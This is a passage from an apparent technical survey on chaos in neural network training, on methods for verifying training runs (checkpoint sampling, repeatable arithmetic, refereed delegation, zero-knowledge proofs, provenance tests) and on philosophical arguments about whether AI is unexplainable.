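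The network learned fastest at a learning rate of about 7.5, where nearly all starting points also began to show a positive exponent. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports a similarly sharp transition in a convolutional network. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) describes a three-layer network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. The size of its final weights and the sharpness of its loss changed smoothly with the learning rate at smaller rates but jumped unpredictably at larger ones.

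These experiments trained on all the data at every step and sometimes used very high learning rates. *The Butterfly Effect* tested a more typical setup, with random batches, and found that the distance between runs did not grow exponentially. Ordinary training is clearly sensitive to small changes, but it is less clear that it is chaotic in the strict sense.

### Riddled basins

Even a chaotic process may have a predictable outcome. A pinball can take an unpredictable path and still always end up in the same hole. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, argue that the outcome of training can be unpredictable too. An outcome's basin is the set of starting points that lead to it. A basin is riddled if every neighborhood of every point in it, however small, has a positive share of starting points that lead to a different outcome.

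Ly and Gong demonstrate this in a network with one input, two hidden units and four weights:

f(x) = ½ · [v_1 · tanh(√2 · u_1 · x) + v_2 · tanh(√2 · u_2 · x)]

Here u_1 and u_2 are the weights into the hidden units, v_1 and v_2 are the weights out of them, and tanh is an S-shaped activation function. They trained it on eight random data points by plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 2.7. If the two units have identical weights, they get identical gradients and stay identical. Likewise, if one unit's weights are the negatives of the other's, they remain so throughout training. Almost every run approached one of these two conditions or diverged, with weights that grew without limit.

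The riddling arises because differences between the units shrink on average but sometimes grow. Once the units are identical, the shared weights never settle and move chaotically, with a Lyapunov exponent of 0.119. Small differences between the units have an average growth rate of −0.019, so nearby runs tend to approach identical units. But the differences grew in 28.9% of 32-step stretches. A run that has come very close to identical units can therefore still escape and end up with opposite units or diverge. Since this can happen at any distance, starting points that escape lie next to starting points that don't.

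Ly and Gong took a 2,047 by 2,047 grid of starting points on a flat slice through the four-dimensional space of weights and coloured each point by its outcome after 1,000 steps. The resulting image looks like a butterfly with finely mixed colours, and magnifying small regions shows more mixing.

They then estimated f(ε), the probability that two starting points end differently when each weight differs by at most ε. They trained 10,000 pairs for each value of ε and found that, for small ε,

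f(ε) ∝ ε^φ, with φ = 0.080

The number φ is the uncertainty exponent. When the border between two basins is smooth, φ is 1, so halving ε halves the chance of a different outcome. With φ = 0.080, halving that chance requires dividing ε by 2^(1/0.080), or about 5,800. If the law holds over the whole range, specifying the weights to 16 decimal places instead of 3 makes a different outcome only about 11 times less likely.

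Knowing more digits of the starting weights does improve prediction, though extremely slowly, and someone with the exact weights can still rerun the training. The difference between the two main outcomes also matters less than the picture suggests. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), every network with opposite units has a twin with identical units that computes exactly the same function. Riddling is a serious problem for approximate methods, because a small error in an early state can change the outcome. But it does not prove that no fast exact method exists, just as chaos does not prove this for the logistic map.

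Ly and Gong also trained about 500,000 larger networks. Their main example had 12 layers and 12,036 weights and learned handwritten digits from data in which half the labels were deliberately wrong. During training, some units in the last hidden layer vanished, meaning their weights shrank to almost zero. Ly and Gong counted each set of vanished units as a separate outcome and found 1,772 outcomes on a single grid. The uncertainty exponent was 0.000 ± 0.002 over ten orders of magnitude, even on a processor with fully repeatable arithmetic. When two starting points differed only in the last bit of a weight, 47.7% of pairs still ended with different units missing.

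An exponent near zero is weaker evidence of riddling in deep networks than in the small model. If chaos lasts long enough to enlarge even the smallest testable change to full size, f(ε) will be flat over the whole range even without riddling. Ly and Gong call riddling only a candidate explanation for deep networks.

The effect also depends on the conditions of training. In the small model, riddling requires symmetries that create competing outcomes, chaotic movement, and a weak pull towards an outcome. It disappeared at a learning rate of 0.1. The larger networks also became reproducible at low learning rates, but they performed worse. In most of the setups Ly and Gong tested, a developer would have to give up some performance to get a predictable outcome.

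### Why the accuracy hardly changes

Apart from a few whose weights all shrank towards zero, the 12-layer networks reached an average accuracy of 97.6%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Two networks from nearby starting points gave different answers on about 2.9% of inputs, however close the starting points were. So runs with very different weights agreed on most answers, and their overall accuracy differed even less.

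Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, explains why the scores agree. He trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Of these networks, 36.2% classified one test photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two answers were independent, 21.97% of the networks should get both right, and 21.83% did. Nearly all other pairs of photographs were also close to independent.

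Independent errors largely cancel out in the total. Suppose a network is certain to answer 9,000 of 10,000 questions correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the other 1,000. Two runs will differ on about 500 questions, or 5% of the test. But the standard deviation of the number of correct answers is √(1,000 · 0.5 · 0.5), or about 16, which is 0.16 percentage points. Jordan calculated a standard deviation of 0.145 points from the success rates of the real photographs, and the measured value was 0.149.

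Chaos therefore doesn't prevent a good forecast of a network's accuracy or of its loss, which developers already predict from smaller runs. It does limit forecasts of single answers. For the photograph with the 36.2% success rate, a forecaster who knows everything except the random seed can do no better than give that percentage. Jordan obtained even that percentage by training 60,000 networks.

The errors don't always cancel, so the seed can affect the overall score too. After four passes through the data, independent errors would have given a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but the measured value was 0.56 because some runs were better overall than others. Jordan also found real differences in quality between runs when training was unstable and when the test data came from a different source than the training data.

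Developers can make individual answers more predictable by averaging the predictions of several networks. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, two single networks disagreed on 10.7% of the photographs, but two averaged groups of 20 networks disagreed on only 2.0%. Each group took 20 times as much training as a single network.

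## Can an outsider check that each state follows from the one before?

An outsider can check a training run, however chaotic, by repeating all of it with the same data and arithmetic. This takes as much computation as the original run, so most verification methods repeat only a small part.

In the usual procedure, a trainer runs the training and a verifier checks it. Before the run, the trainer commits to the data, the code and the random seed by publishing a cryptographic hash of each. A hash is a short string of digits that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The trainer can therefore keep the files private but can't replace them later without the change being detectable.

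During the run, the trainer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and hashes it. To keep the published record short, the trainer can hash these hashes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until only one is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash, its root, commits the trainer to every checkpoint. With a million checkpoints, the trainer needs to reveal only about 20 hashes to show that a particular checkpoint belongs to the tree.

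After the run, the verifier randomly picks some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each one, the trainer provides the starting checkpoint and the batches. The verifier checks these against the published hashes, reruns the steps and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

A trainer who knew in advance which intervals would be checked could run only those honestly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) presents a check for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) by an outside company. The trainer must seal the whole record before a public source of random numbers determines the intervals. Each checkpoint must also hold the full state, not just the weights.

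### What random checks miss

If a fraction s of the intervals is false, a random check lands on a correct interval with probability 1 − s. The probability that k checks find at least one false interval is therefore

1 − (1 − s)^k

If 1% of the intervals are false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one. This is true whether the run has ten thousand intervals or ten million, so sampling saves the most work on long runs. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for a system that checks scientists' training runs, and reports measured detection rates that roughly match it.

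Sampling is much worse at finding a rare error. If one interval among 100,000 is false, a verifier who checks 1,000 of them will miss it 99% of the time. To find it with 95% probability, the verifier would have to check 95,000. A single false interval can change the final network. As Xia and colleagues point out, the trainer may compute every later step correctly from the wrong state, so checks of the later intervals find no error.

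A verifier can try to catch more errors by checking suspicious steps more often. In ReplayAudit, the trainer reports the loss and the size of the weight change at every step, and the verifier samples extra steps from those with the most unusual values. Xia and colleagues planted errors in 200-step training runs of a model with 7 billion weights. The steps with the most unusual values included 9 of the 15 with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of the 15 where the trainer skipped the update.

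Xia and colleagues then timed complete audits of a smaller model, with enough checks for a 90% chance of selecting a planted error. Compared with uniform sampling, the targeted method took 49% and 67% less time in two settings with wrong learning rates, and 38% more in one with skipped updates. However, they used the positions of the planted errors to set the number of checks, and a real verifier wouldn't know those positions.

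Examining only the reported statistics, without rerunning anything, would take even less computation. Nguyen and colleagues tried this on 2,700 runs of small networks with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They could detect strong tampering with the training steps from gradient statistics, but none of the detectors they tested could tell fabricated runs from honest ones. Distinguishing those required rerunning parts of the computation.

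### A log with a tolerance

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced this kind of record for neural networks. The log contains the weights at regular intervals, the list of examples in each batch, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. For each pass through the data, the verifier reruns the intervals in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues expected errors to be easiest to detect there, because valid updates tend to be small.

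The verifier also checks where the run began. Random initial weights follow a known distribution, and a statistical test can show whether the first weights in the log fit it. The weights of a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 stopped passing this test after an average of seven training steps. If a run starts from an existing network instead, the trainer has to supply a log for that network too.

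An honest rerun may not give exactly the same weights, because computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, 1.004 rounds to 1.00, and so does the next sum. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same networks on three types of Nvidia GPU with identical software, seed and data order. The weights still diverged, since small differences can grow during training.

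Jia and colleagues therefore let the verifier accept an interval if

‖W′ − W‖ ≤ δ

where W′ is the list of weights from the rerun, W is the list in the log, and δ is a tolerance chosen beforehand. To find a sensible value, they used the distance between two independently trained networks as the unit. They reran all 78,000 steps of the CIFAR-10 network from the same initial weights with the same batches, and the result was 0.955 units away from the original. The rerun had produced a network almost as different as an unrelated one. After a single step, the distance was only 0.001. Errors also stayed well below 1 when the trainer saved a checkpoint about once per pass through the data. The tolerance has to lie above the error of an honest rerun and below 1.

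A tolerance can't distinguish rounding from other causes of a small difference. Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much work as training, but researchers have since demonstrated forged logs that pass the check and take less work than training.

### Making the arithmetic repeatable

If both parties round exactly the same way, the verifier doesn't need a tolerance. A single mismatched bit then shows that the record is false or that a machine failed, and the parties can compare short hashes instead of gigabytes of weights.

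Jia and colleagues treated rounding differences as unavoidable noise, so they thought nobody could reproduce a long run exactly. When they switched on their software's deterministic settings, the reproduction error fell by about 40% for one network and hardly at all for another. The settings also slowed training and lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point. Five years later, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They used a 16-bit number format, which is much closer to current practice than what the older experiments used.

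Such settings usually make results repeatable on one type of GPU but not across types. Srivastava and colleagues solved this for some pairs of GPUs by controlling the rounding. The trainer and the verifier both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's results to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences. The results can still differ when a value falls almost exactly halfway between two possible rounded values. For example, if we round to whole numbers, 2.4999 on the trainer's GPU becomes 2, while 2.5001 on the verifier's becomes 3. The trainer therefore records in a log that it rounded down, and the verifier does the same.

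The trainer logs a rounding direction only for values close to the midpoint and marks all others to be ignored, because copying the direction every time would introduce errors. Suppose the trainer gets 2.0001 and the verifier gets 1.9999. Both round to 2, but the trainer rounds down and the verifier rounds up, so copying "down" would give the verifier 1.

This made full runs identical on all three types of GPU, for an image network with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. It increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 and verification time by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7. The compressed log took up 18 to 96 megabytes per step, although the verifier needed only about 20 to 25 of its entries. At 20 megabytes per step, a million-step run would need a 20-terabyte log.

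Another solution is to fix the order of the additions. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute the entries in any order, as long as it adds the terms within each entry in a fixed order. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, built a library of such operations called RepOps and compared it with standard software. The table gives the extra time RepOps took.

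| Model and task | Older GPU (T4, 16 GB) | Newer GPU (A100) |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million weights | 258% | 312% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion weights | 374% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning Llama, 8 billion weights | not tested | 126% |

The overhead was smaller for large matrices, which keep a GPU busy even when the order of operations is fixed. But the library worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per run. Developers train large models on many GPUs, and the result then also depends on the order in which the GPUs' contributions arrive. Arun and colleagues left that problem to later work.

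### Narrowing a dispute to one operation

Repeatable arithmetic makes it possible to find one false step without searching the whole run. In Verde, a client gives the same job to two trainers and compares the hashes of their final states. If the hashes differ, a referee looks for where the two runs first diverged. This idea, called refereed delegation, comes from earlier work by Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum on ordinary computer programs.

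Suppose the run has a million steps. Each trainer sends the hashes of 100 evenly spaced checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one on which they disagree. The error must lie in the 10,000 steps before it. The trainers rerun those steps and send 100 hashes from within them, which narrows the error to 100 steps. One more round narrows it to a single step. The reruns add about 1% to each trainer's original computation.

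The referee then divides the step into operations such as matrix multiplications, and compares the trainers' hashes of each operation's inputs and outputs to find an operation where the inputs match but the outputs differ. The referee computes only this operation and rejects the trainer who got it wrong. According to Arun and colleagues, this takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

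This method will catch a single false step among 100,000 as long as the step changes the final state and the other trainer is honest. It requires a second full training run, on top of the overhead for repeatable arithmetic. If both trainers are dishonest, the client may accept a wrong result, and if they agree on the same wrong result, there won't be a dispute. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, an auditor whom the client trusts replaces the second trainer and uses a similar search.

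In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) avoid the second run by checking the first one while it happens. At every step, their system takes a fingerprint of the weights by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed, narrower matrix and hashing the much smaller result. Each step must start from the fingerprint the previous step ended with, and the system reruns a random 1% of the steps. For a language model with 2 billion weights, this increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system almost always detected changes to the training data that were large enough for meaningful poisoning (planting harmful examples).

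These checks run on the trainer's own machine, so the trainer must not be able to tamper with the checking program. Liu and Sharma's security proof assumes strong cryptography to prevent this, but their fast version relies on scrambled code that they assume the trainer can't alter or imitate. Some chips offer a similar guarantee in hardware by signing a statement about the program they ran. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose this protection completely if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

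### Proofs that hide the weights and the data

In most of these methods, someone other than the trainer must see at least some of the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For training, the statement is roughly that the trainer knows a data set and a series of states that match the published commitments, and that each state follows from the one before. In 2023 Sanjam Garg and colleagues formulated the idea for machine learning and tested it on logistic regression, a simple model with one layer of weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a single use of a finished network, because training is long, often random, and carries a state from step to step.

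To build such a proof, the trainer multiplies every weight, signal and gradient by a fixed scale, rounds the result to a whole number, and calculates with remainders after division by a large prime. A training step then becomes a system of equations covering the forward pass, which computes the network's outputs and the loss, the backward pass, which computes the gradient, and the optimizer's update. Sums and products go into the equations directly. For functions such as the exponential, the proof shows that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

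Checking billions of equations one by one would take far too long. Many systems therefore use the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a whole table of numbers to a claim about a single point. Suppose the trainer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7 and claims that they add up to 17. We can write the four numbers as the values of one polynomial,

T(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

which gives 3 at (0, 0), 5 at (0, 1), 2 at (1, 0) and 7 at (1, 1). The check then takes two rounds:

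1. The trainer adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, g(x) = 8 + x. The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 17, picks a random x, say 4, and computes g(4) = 12.
2. The trainer sends h(y) = T(4, y) = −1 + 14y. The verifier confirms that h(0) + h(1) = 12, picks a random y, say 10, and computes h(10) = 139.

Finally, the trainer uses the commitment to prove that T(4, 10) is 139. A trainer who claimed that the sum was 18 would have to send a wrong line in the first round, such as 8 + 2x. Two different lines meet in at most one point, and the verifier picks x from about 2^255 possible values, so the verifier almost always catches a false claim. A table with a billion entries needs about 30 rounds. Real systems also add random masks so the messages reveal nothing about the numbers.

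Such a proof takes far longer to produce than to check. Kaizen, a system that Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues published in 2024, needs roughly 15 minutes to prove one training step for a version of the image network VGG-11 with 10 million weights and 16 images per batch. Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes. One pass through the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10 takes 3,125 such steps, so proving it would take about a month at Kaizen's 15 minutes per step. The verifier needs 0.13 seconds. Kaizen combines the proofs for successive steps into one, which keeps the final proof under two megabytes.

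The proving time depends heavily on the method. Liu and Sharma cite a system, zkDL, that can prove an update in less than a second for a network of about the same size, but they still consider such methods too slow to be practical in most cases.

Fine-tuning looks like an easier target. In 2025 Akgul and colleagues described VFT, a proof scheme for a method called LoRA, which freezes the original weights W_0 and trains only a small correction:

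W = W_0 + c · B · A

Here c is a constant, and B and A are two narrow matrices. If W_0 is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights, while B and A with a width of 16 contain about 131,000 together. The optimizer therefore updates less than 1% as many weights. But signals and gradients still pass through the frozen weights at every step, and the proof has to cover those computations too. VeriLoRA, a scheme by Liao and colleagues, also covers this kind of fine-tuning.

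All these proofs concern the rounded whole-number calculation, not the exact one it approximates. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, found a way to prove that a result is close to the exact answer even though both parties round. Their verifier always accepts results within a small distance Δ_0 of the exact answer and almost always rejects those farther away than a larger distance Δ. This was difficult because each check has to allow a small error, which a dishonest party could exploit repeatedly. So far this is a theorem about layered calculations made of additions and multiplications, and the number of digits it requires grows with the number of layers. A training run has very many layers in this sense, because every step adds more.

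### Proving the result instead of the path

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, leave the training steps out of the proof. The trainer first commits to the finished weights. The auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the network's loss on it. Because the auditor chooses the text after the commitment, the trainer can't adjust the network to do well on it. The proof covers one forward pass, so the computation it requires doesn't depend on how long the training took.

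The table compares this with two systems that prove training steps, Kaizen and ZKAudit, a 2024 system by Suppakit Waiwitlikhit and colleagues.

| System | Network | What it proves | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | VGG-11, 10.1 million weights | One training step | 882 s | 0.13 s |
| ZKAudit | MobileNet v2, 3.5 million weights | One training step | 328 s | 0.006 s |
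| zkLLMPoT | Four models, 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights | Loss on 512 tokens | 41–59 s | Under 0.5 s |
| zkLLMPoT | One model, 13 billion weights | Loss on 512 tokens | 131 s | Under 0.5 s |

The zkLLMPoT times are estimates. Liang and colleagues timed the main operations separately, on artificial data with the dimensions of real models, and added up the times. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, but the trainer does this only once per model.

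Such a proof contains no information about the path, including which data the trainer used, whether they followed the declared update rule, or whether they did any training at all. Someone who copied the weights from another developer, or reached them with a forecasting method such as RELEX, could produce it just as easily. The proof may be enough for a customer who cares only about performance, but a regulator who wants to know whether a developer used forbidden data would learn almost nothing from it.

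### Signs of descent in a finished network

Sometimes an outsider has no record of the training, only two finished networks, and suspects that one was derived from the other. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) gives statistical tests for this case. They assume that the two networks started from independent random weights, and measure how unlikely their similarity would be under that assumption.

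One such test relies on the fact that swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. If two networks began independently, unit 5 in one has no special relation to unit 5 in the other, so shuffling one network's units shouldn't make the two less similar on average. If one network descends from the other, their units still correspond, so shuffling makes the networks less similar.

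Suppose the original order gives a closer match than any of 99 random shuffles. For independent networks this happens at most once in 100 cases, so the p-value is 0.01. These p-values are exact under the test's assumptions about the architecture and the training, so a threshold of 1% gives false alarms for at most 1% of unrelated pairs. Among 200 unrelated pairs that could mean two false alarms, so large comparisons need a stricter threshold.

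The researchers compared 21 publicly available models, which form 210 pairs, and correctly identified every related pair. The tests worked even after long fine-tuning. A second test compares the activity of hidden units instead and is harder to fool by rearranging the weights. It works between different architectures, and it identified the parts of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 that Meta had used to start the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2. Its p-values are not exact, though in the experiments they behaved as if they were.

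A model's descent from another can also leave traces in its outputs. A language model tends to remember text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. If a developer shuffled the training data at random, an unrelated model should do better on the later part only by chance. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to build exact tests of whether someone else's model, or a text it produced, is independent of the developer's model. An outsider often can't run these tests because they require the developer's training data, which many companies won't disclose. They also require either a lot of text from the suspected model or retraining several models.

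In 2023 Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud checked training records using the fact that a network tends to do unusually well on examples it has just seen. A checkpoint should therefore show traces of the latest batches in the log. These traces can confirm that the declared examples were used, but Liu and Sharma found that the method can't reliably detect undeclared data that a trainer added to them.

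None of these tests can establish that each state follows from the one before, because two networks may share an ancestor even if the trainer of one broke every declared rule after that point.

### One valid path among many

If a verifier confirms every step of a record, the record shows that a valid path leads from the declared start to the final weights. It doesn't show whether the declared data were harmless or whether this was the trainer's only attempt. A trainer could run fifty seeds and submit the best one, and the record of that run would still be correct. SciCheck keeps a list of every attempt a scientist submits, but Nguyen and colleagues let scientists experiment freely beforehand and don't try to verify how they chose the submitted settings.

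Other valid paths may lead to the same weights. Jia and colleagues suspect that several training paths usually pass through any given state of a deep network. Even with a fixed starting point, data order and update rule, training can take different paths if the rule doesn't specify how to round every value. In the scheme by Srivastava and colleagues, n borderline values allow up to 2^n slightly different networks, all of which would pass the check.

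A correct record also doesn't show that the training run was the shortest way to compute the result. A verifier could confirm all fifty steps of the one-weight network's run, even though seven multiplications are enough to compute the last weight.

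## Do the limits of explanation also limit verification?

Several writers argue that nobody will ever fully explain a large neural network. Even if they are right, a verifier can still rerun training steps and compare hashes, because this doesn't require knowing what any weight means. But people who also expect a "verified" training run to come with a full explanation of the network would not get one.

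### A readable rule with unreadable results

Older AI programs were mostly symbolic. A programmer wrote rules such as "if the applicant has defaulted on a loan, refuse", and anyone could trace a decision from rule to rule. A neural network is sub-symbolic, which means its knowledge is stored in many numerical weights instead of readable rules and symbols. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky popularized the term in 1988.

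Even a trivial task can end up in this form. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden units and no activation functions:

h_1 = 0.6 · x_1 + 0.8 · x_2

h_2 = 0.8 · x_1 − 0.6 · x_2

output = 0.6 · h_1 + 0.8 · h_2

If we multiply this out, the x_2 terms cancel and the output is exactly x_1. A programmer would have written "return the first number", but in the network neither hidden unit holds the first number, and two of the six weights multiply x_2, which has no effect on the output. Further training won't change the weights, because the outputs are already exactly right and the gradient is zero. Infinitely many other settings of the weights compute the same function.

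The update rule is readable because it is short and general. It is designed to lower the loss, not to produce weights that people can read. Most of the detail in the trained weights comes from the data. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, while the trained network has millions of weights.

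A network may also divide up its task in a way that no person would. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, trained a small network on 262,144 points from an artificial landscape with a peak, a crater and some ripples. The formula for the landscape fits on one line, but a network of ReLU units can only produce surfaces made of flat pieces. This one approximated the landscape with a great many of them, so someone reading its roughly 700 weights would not find a cosine or a crater there.

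In a 2009 paper on computer simulation, the philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person doesn't know all the elements that matter for knowledge about it. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all those elements.

Whether training is essentially opaque depends on what counts as relevant. If every weight is relevant, training is essentially opaque, because a person reading one weight per second would need about 32 years to read a single checkpoint with a billion weights. Someone who wants to know why the loss fell in stages can ignore most of those digits. Confirming a training step requires all of them, but a computer can do the comparison.

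### Yampolskiy's case for unexplainability

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes the best-known argument that this opacity is permanent in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which defines two limits. Unexplainability means that some decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. Incomprehensibility means that, for some decisions, no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation. Yampolskiy is mainly concerned with superintelligent systems and grants that people can fully explain a program that plays tic-tac-toe.

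The argument for unexplainability has three premises:

1. A network's decision depends on all of its input features and weights, of which there may be billions.
2. An exact report of all these contributions is just a copy of the network, and a copy explains nothing.
3. Any simpler account leaves out some of the contributions, so it is not fully accurate.

Yampolskiy gives the example of a network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to approve a mortgage. If the bank names only the two most important facts, its explanation is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

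But leaving out contributions doesn't always make an explanation inaccurate. Suppose the network adds up points and approves anyone with zero or more. A past default subtracts 50 points, and the other 99 facts can add at most 40 in total. Then "we refused you because of your default" is a complete and exact reason for the refusal, since no change to the other facts could have reversed it. The applicant asked about the decision, so the explanation can omit their exact score.

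The second premise also counts against the third. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, collects the conditions philosophers usually place on explanations. An explanation must not contain irrelevant information, it may be highly idealized, and understanding comes in degrees. A copy of the network fails as an explanation by these standards, so it makes little sense to fault other explanations for containing less than the copy does.

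However, some decisions won't have a short reason. If an applicant ends up at −1 after a hundred small gains and losses, there may be no explanation of the refusal much shorter than the full list. So Yampolskiy's conclusion is plausible for some decisions, which is all his definition requires, but we can't infer from his premises how common such decisions are.

Yampolskiy uses lossless compression to make the argument more rigorous. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. A lossless method can shorten fewer than one string in a thousand by more than ten bits. We can write any decision, together with the model and data behind it, as a string, so some decisions must be incompressible.

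This is true of strings in general, but trained weights are unusual strings. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) mentions a study that could predict up to 95% of a model's weights from the remaining 5%. Given the data, the training code, settings and seed are enough to reproduce every weight exactly, provided the arithmetic is repeatable. Together they are an extremely good lossless compression of the weights, but they don't explain any of the network's decisions.

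A short description can still be hard to understand, as a zip file is when opened in a text editor. Yampolskiy's own literature survey quotes a remark that algorithmic complexity measures the amount of information, not how hard it is to understand.

He considers avoiding the problem by having an AI make only decisions it can explain, but objects that it would then no longer make the best decisions. That follows only if the best decisions are among those it can't explain, which nobody has shown.

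A more careful version of the compression argument rests on a 2025 theorem, cited in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026), that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. The reasoning is that if a model's complexity is the length of the shortest program with the same behaviour, any shorter program must behave differently on at least one input. But the failure might occur on only one input in a trillion, perhaps one that nobody will ever enter.

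In the Future of Life Institute's *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI* (2021), Yampolskiy likewise concedes that an explanation may be good enough if it omits only the last variable. He expects the unexplained share to grow as AI systems become more capable relative to people. This forecast may be right, but it needs evidence about actual systems.

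### Can a smaller mind understand a larger one?

Yampolskiy argues that humans can never fully understand some possible minds. A human mind has finitely many possible states and these other minds have far more, so by the pigeonhole principle, a human mind can't have a separate state for each state of the larger mind.

A system can have more states than the human brain and still be simple enough for a person to understand. One example is a row of a trillion lamps in which every lamp switches from on to off, or from off to on, each second. The row has 2^1,000,000,000,000 states, while the brain has only 2^86,000,000,000 if we crudely count each of its 86 billion neurons as either on or off. Nobody can picture all the lamps at once, but the switching rule describes the row's behaviour completely, and a child could use it to work out what any lamp will do an hour from now.

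The number of states therefore limits what a person can hold in mind, but not what they can understand. The lamps are easy to understand because they follow a simple pattern. A trained network may have no pattern that simple, but then the obstacle is the lack of a simple pattern, not the pigeonhole principle. People can also keep a complete account on paper or disk. Yampolskiy agrees in the interview that such tools help, though he doubts they are enough.

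Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical statements and their explanations to proofs. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has true statements it cannot prove, so by analogy some decisions would have no explanation. The analogy fails for actual decisions because Gödel's unprovable statements are about infinitely many numbers, while "This network refuses this application" is about a finite calculation. Anyone can prove it by running the network. Yampolskiy adds that his translation of decisions into statements need not preserve what the decisions are about.

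The remaining argument appeals to differences in ability. Adults give children simplified answers, universities test students before teaching them quantum physics, and people can hold only about seven items in short-term memory. Some explanations would plausibly be too long or too difficult for anyone. But one of Yampolskiy's own examples suggests that people can check some explanations they couldn't have found. A superhuman chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves, and a patient club player could verify the sequence.

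Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's point that "impossible" can mean either mathematically proven impossible from stated axioms or "I can't see any way to do that." The 2019 paper calls its conclusions impossibility results, but most are impossible only in the second sense. Its theorems are sound, but the step from each theorem to explanations is weak.

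Both of Yampolskiy's definitions concern the decisions of a finished system, so they don't directly apply to training, but we could adapt them. A record of the full state at every step of a million-step run is about a million times as long as a record of one state, and any summary of it omits something. But people who ask why training went as it did rarely want the whole record. For deep linear networks, a single formula explains why the loss falls in stages without listing the weights at every step.

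### Two stronger claims

Havlík argues that there is no analytical way to infer a network's abilities from the behaviour of its individual neurons, or the neurons' behaviour from the network's abilities. He tentatively calls these two levels of description "symmetrically irreducible".

A network's abilities can be explained even though they don't reveal the details of its neurons. The network that returns its first input uses the weights 0.6 and 0.8, but its behavior doesn't show this, because countless other weights would produce the same outputs. Similarly, physicists can explain the temperature of a gas even though the temperature doesn't reveal where each molecule is.

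Anyone with a network's weights can find out what it does on a given input by running it, so the explanation Havlík finds missing is a derivation that doesn't rely on running the network case by case. For the toy network, a line of algebra is enough. No general method is known for large networks, but that doesn't rule out a derivation for a particular one, and researchers have worked out the algorithms of some small trained networks from their weights.

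Cheng makes the bolder claim that the valuable capabilities of language models are exactly those that human-readable rules can't fully capture, and argues for it by contradiction.

1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. Then some set of human-readable rules would describe its behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system, a type of program from the 1980s that applied if-then rules taken from interviews with experts.
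4. History has shown that expert systems are strictly weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the assumption.

The fourth step doesn't support the fifth. The expert systems people wrote by hand were weaker than language models, but a set of rules that matched a language model on every input would, by definition, be just as capable. The failure of earlier, much smaller sets isn't a reason to think no such set could exist, so Cheng needs a different one.

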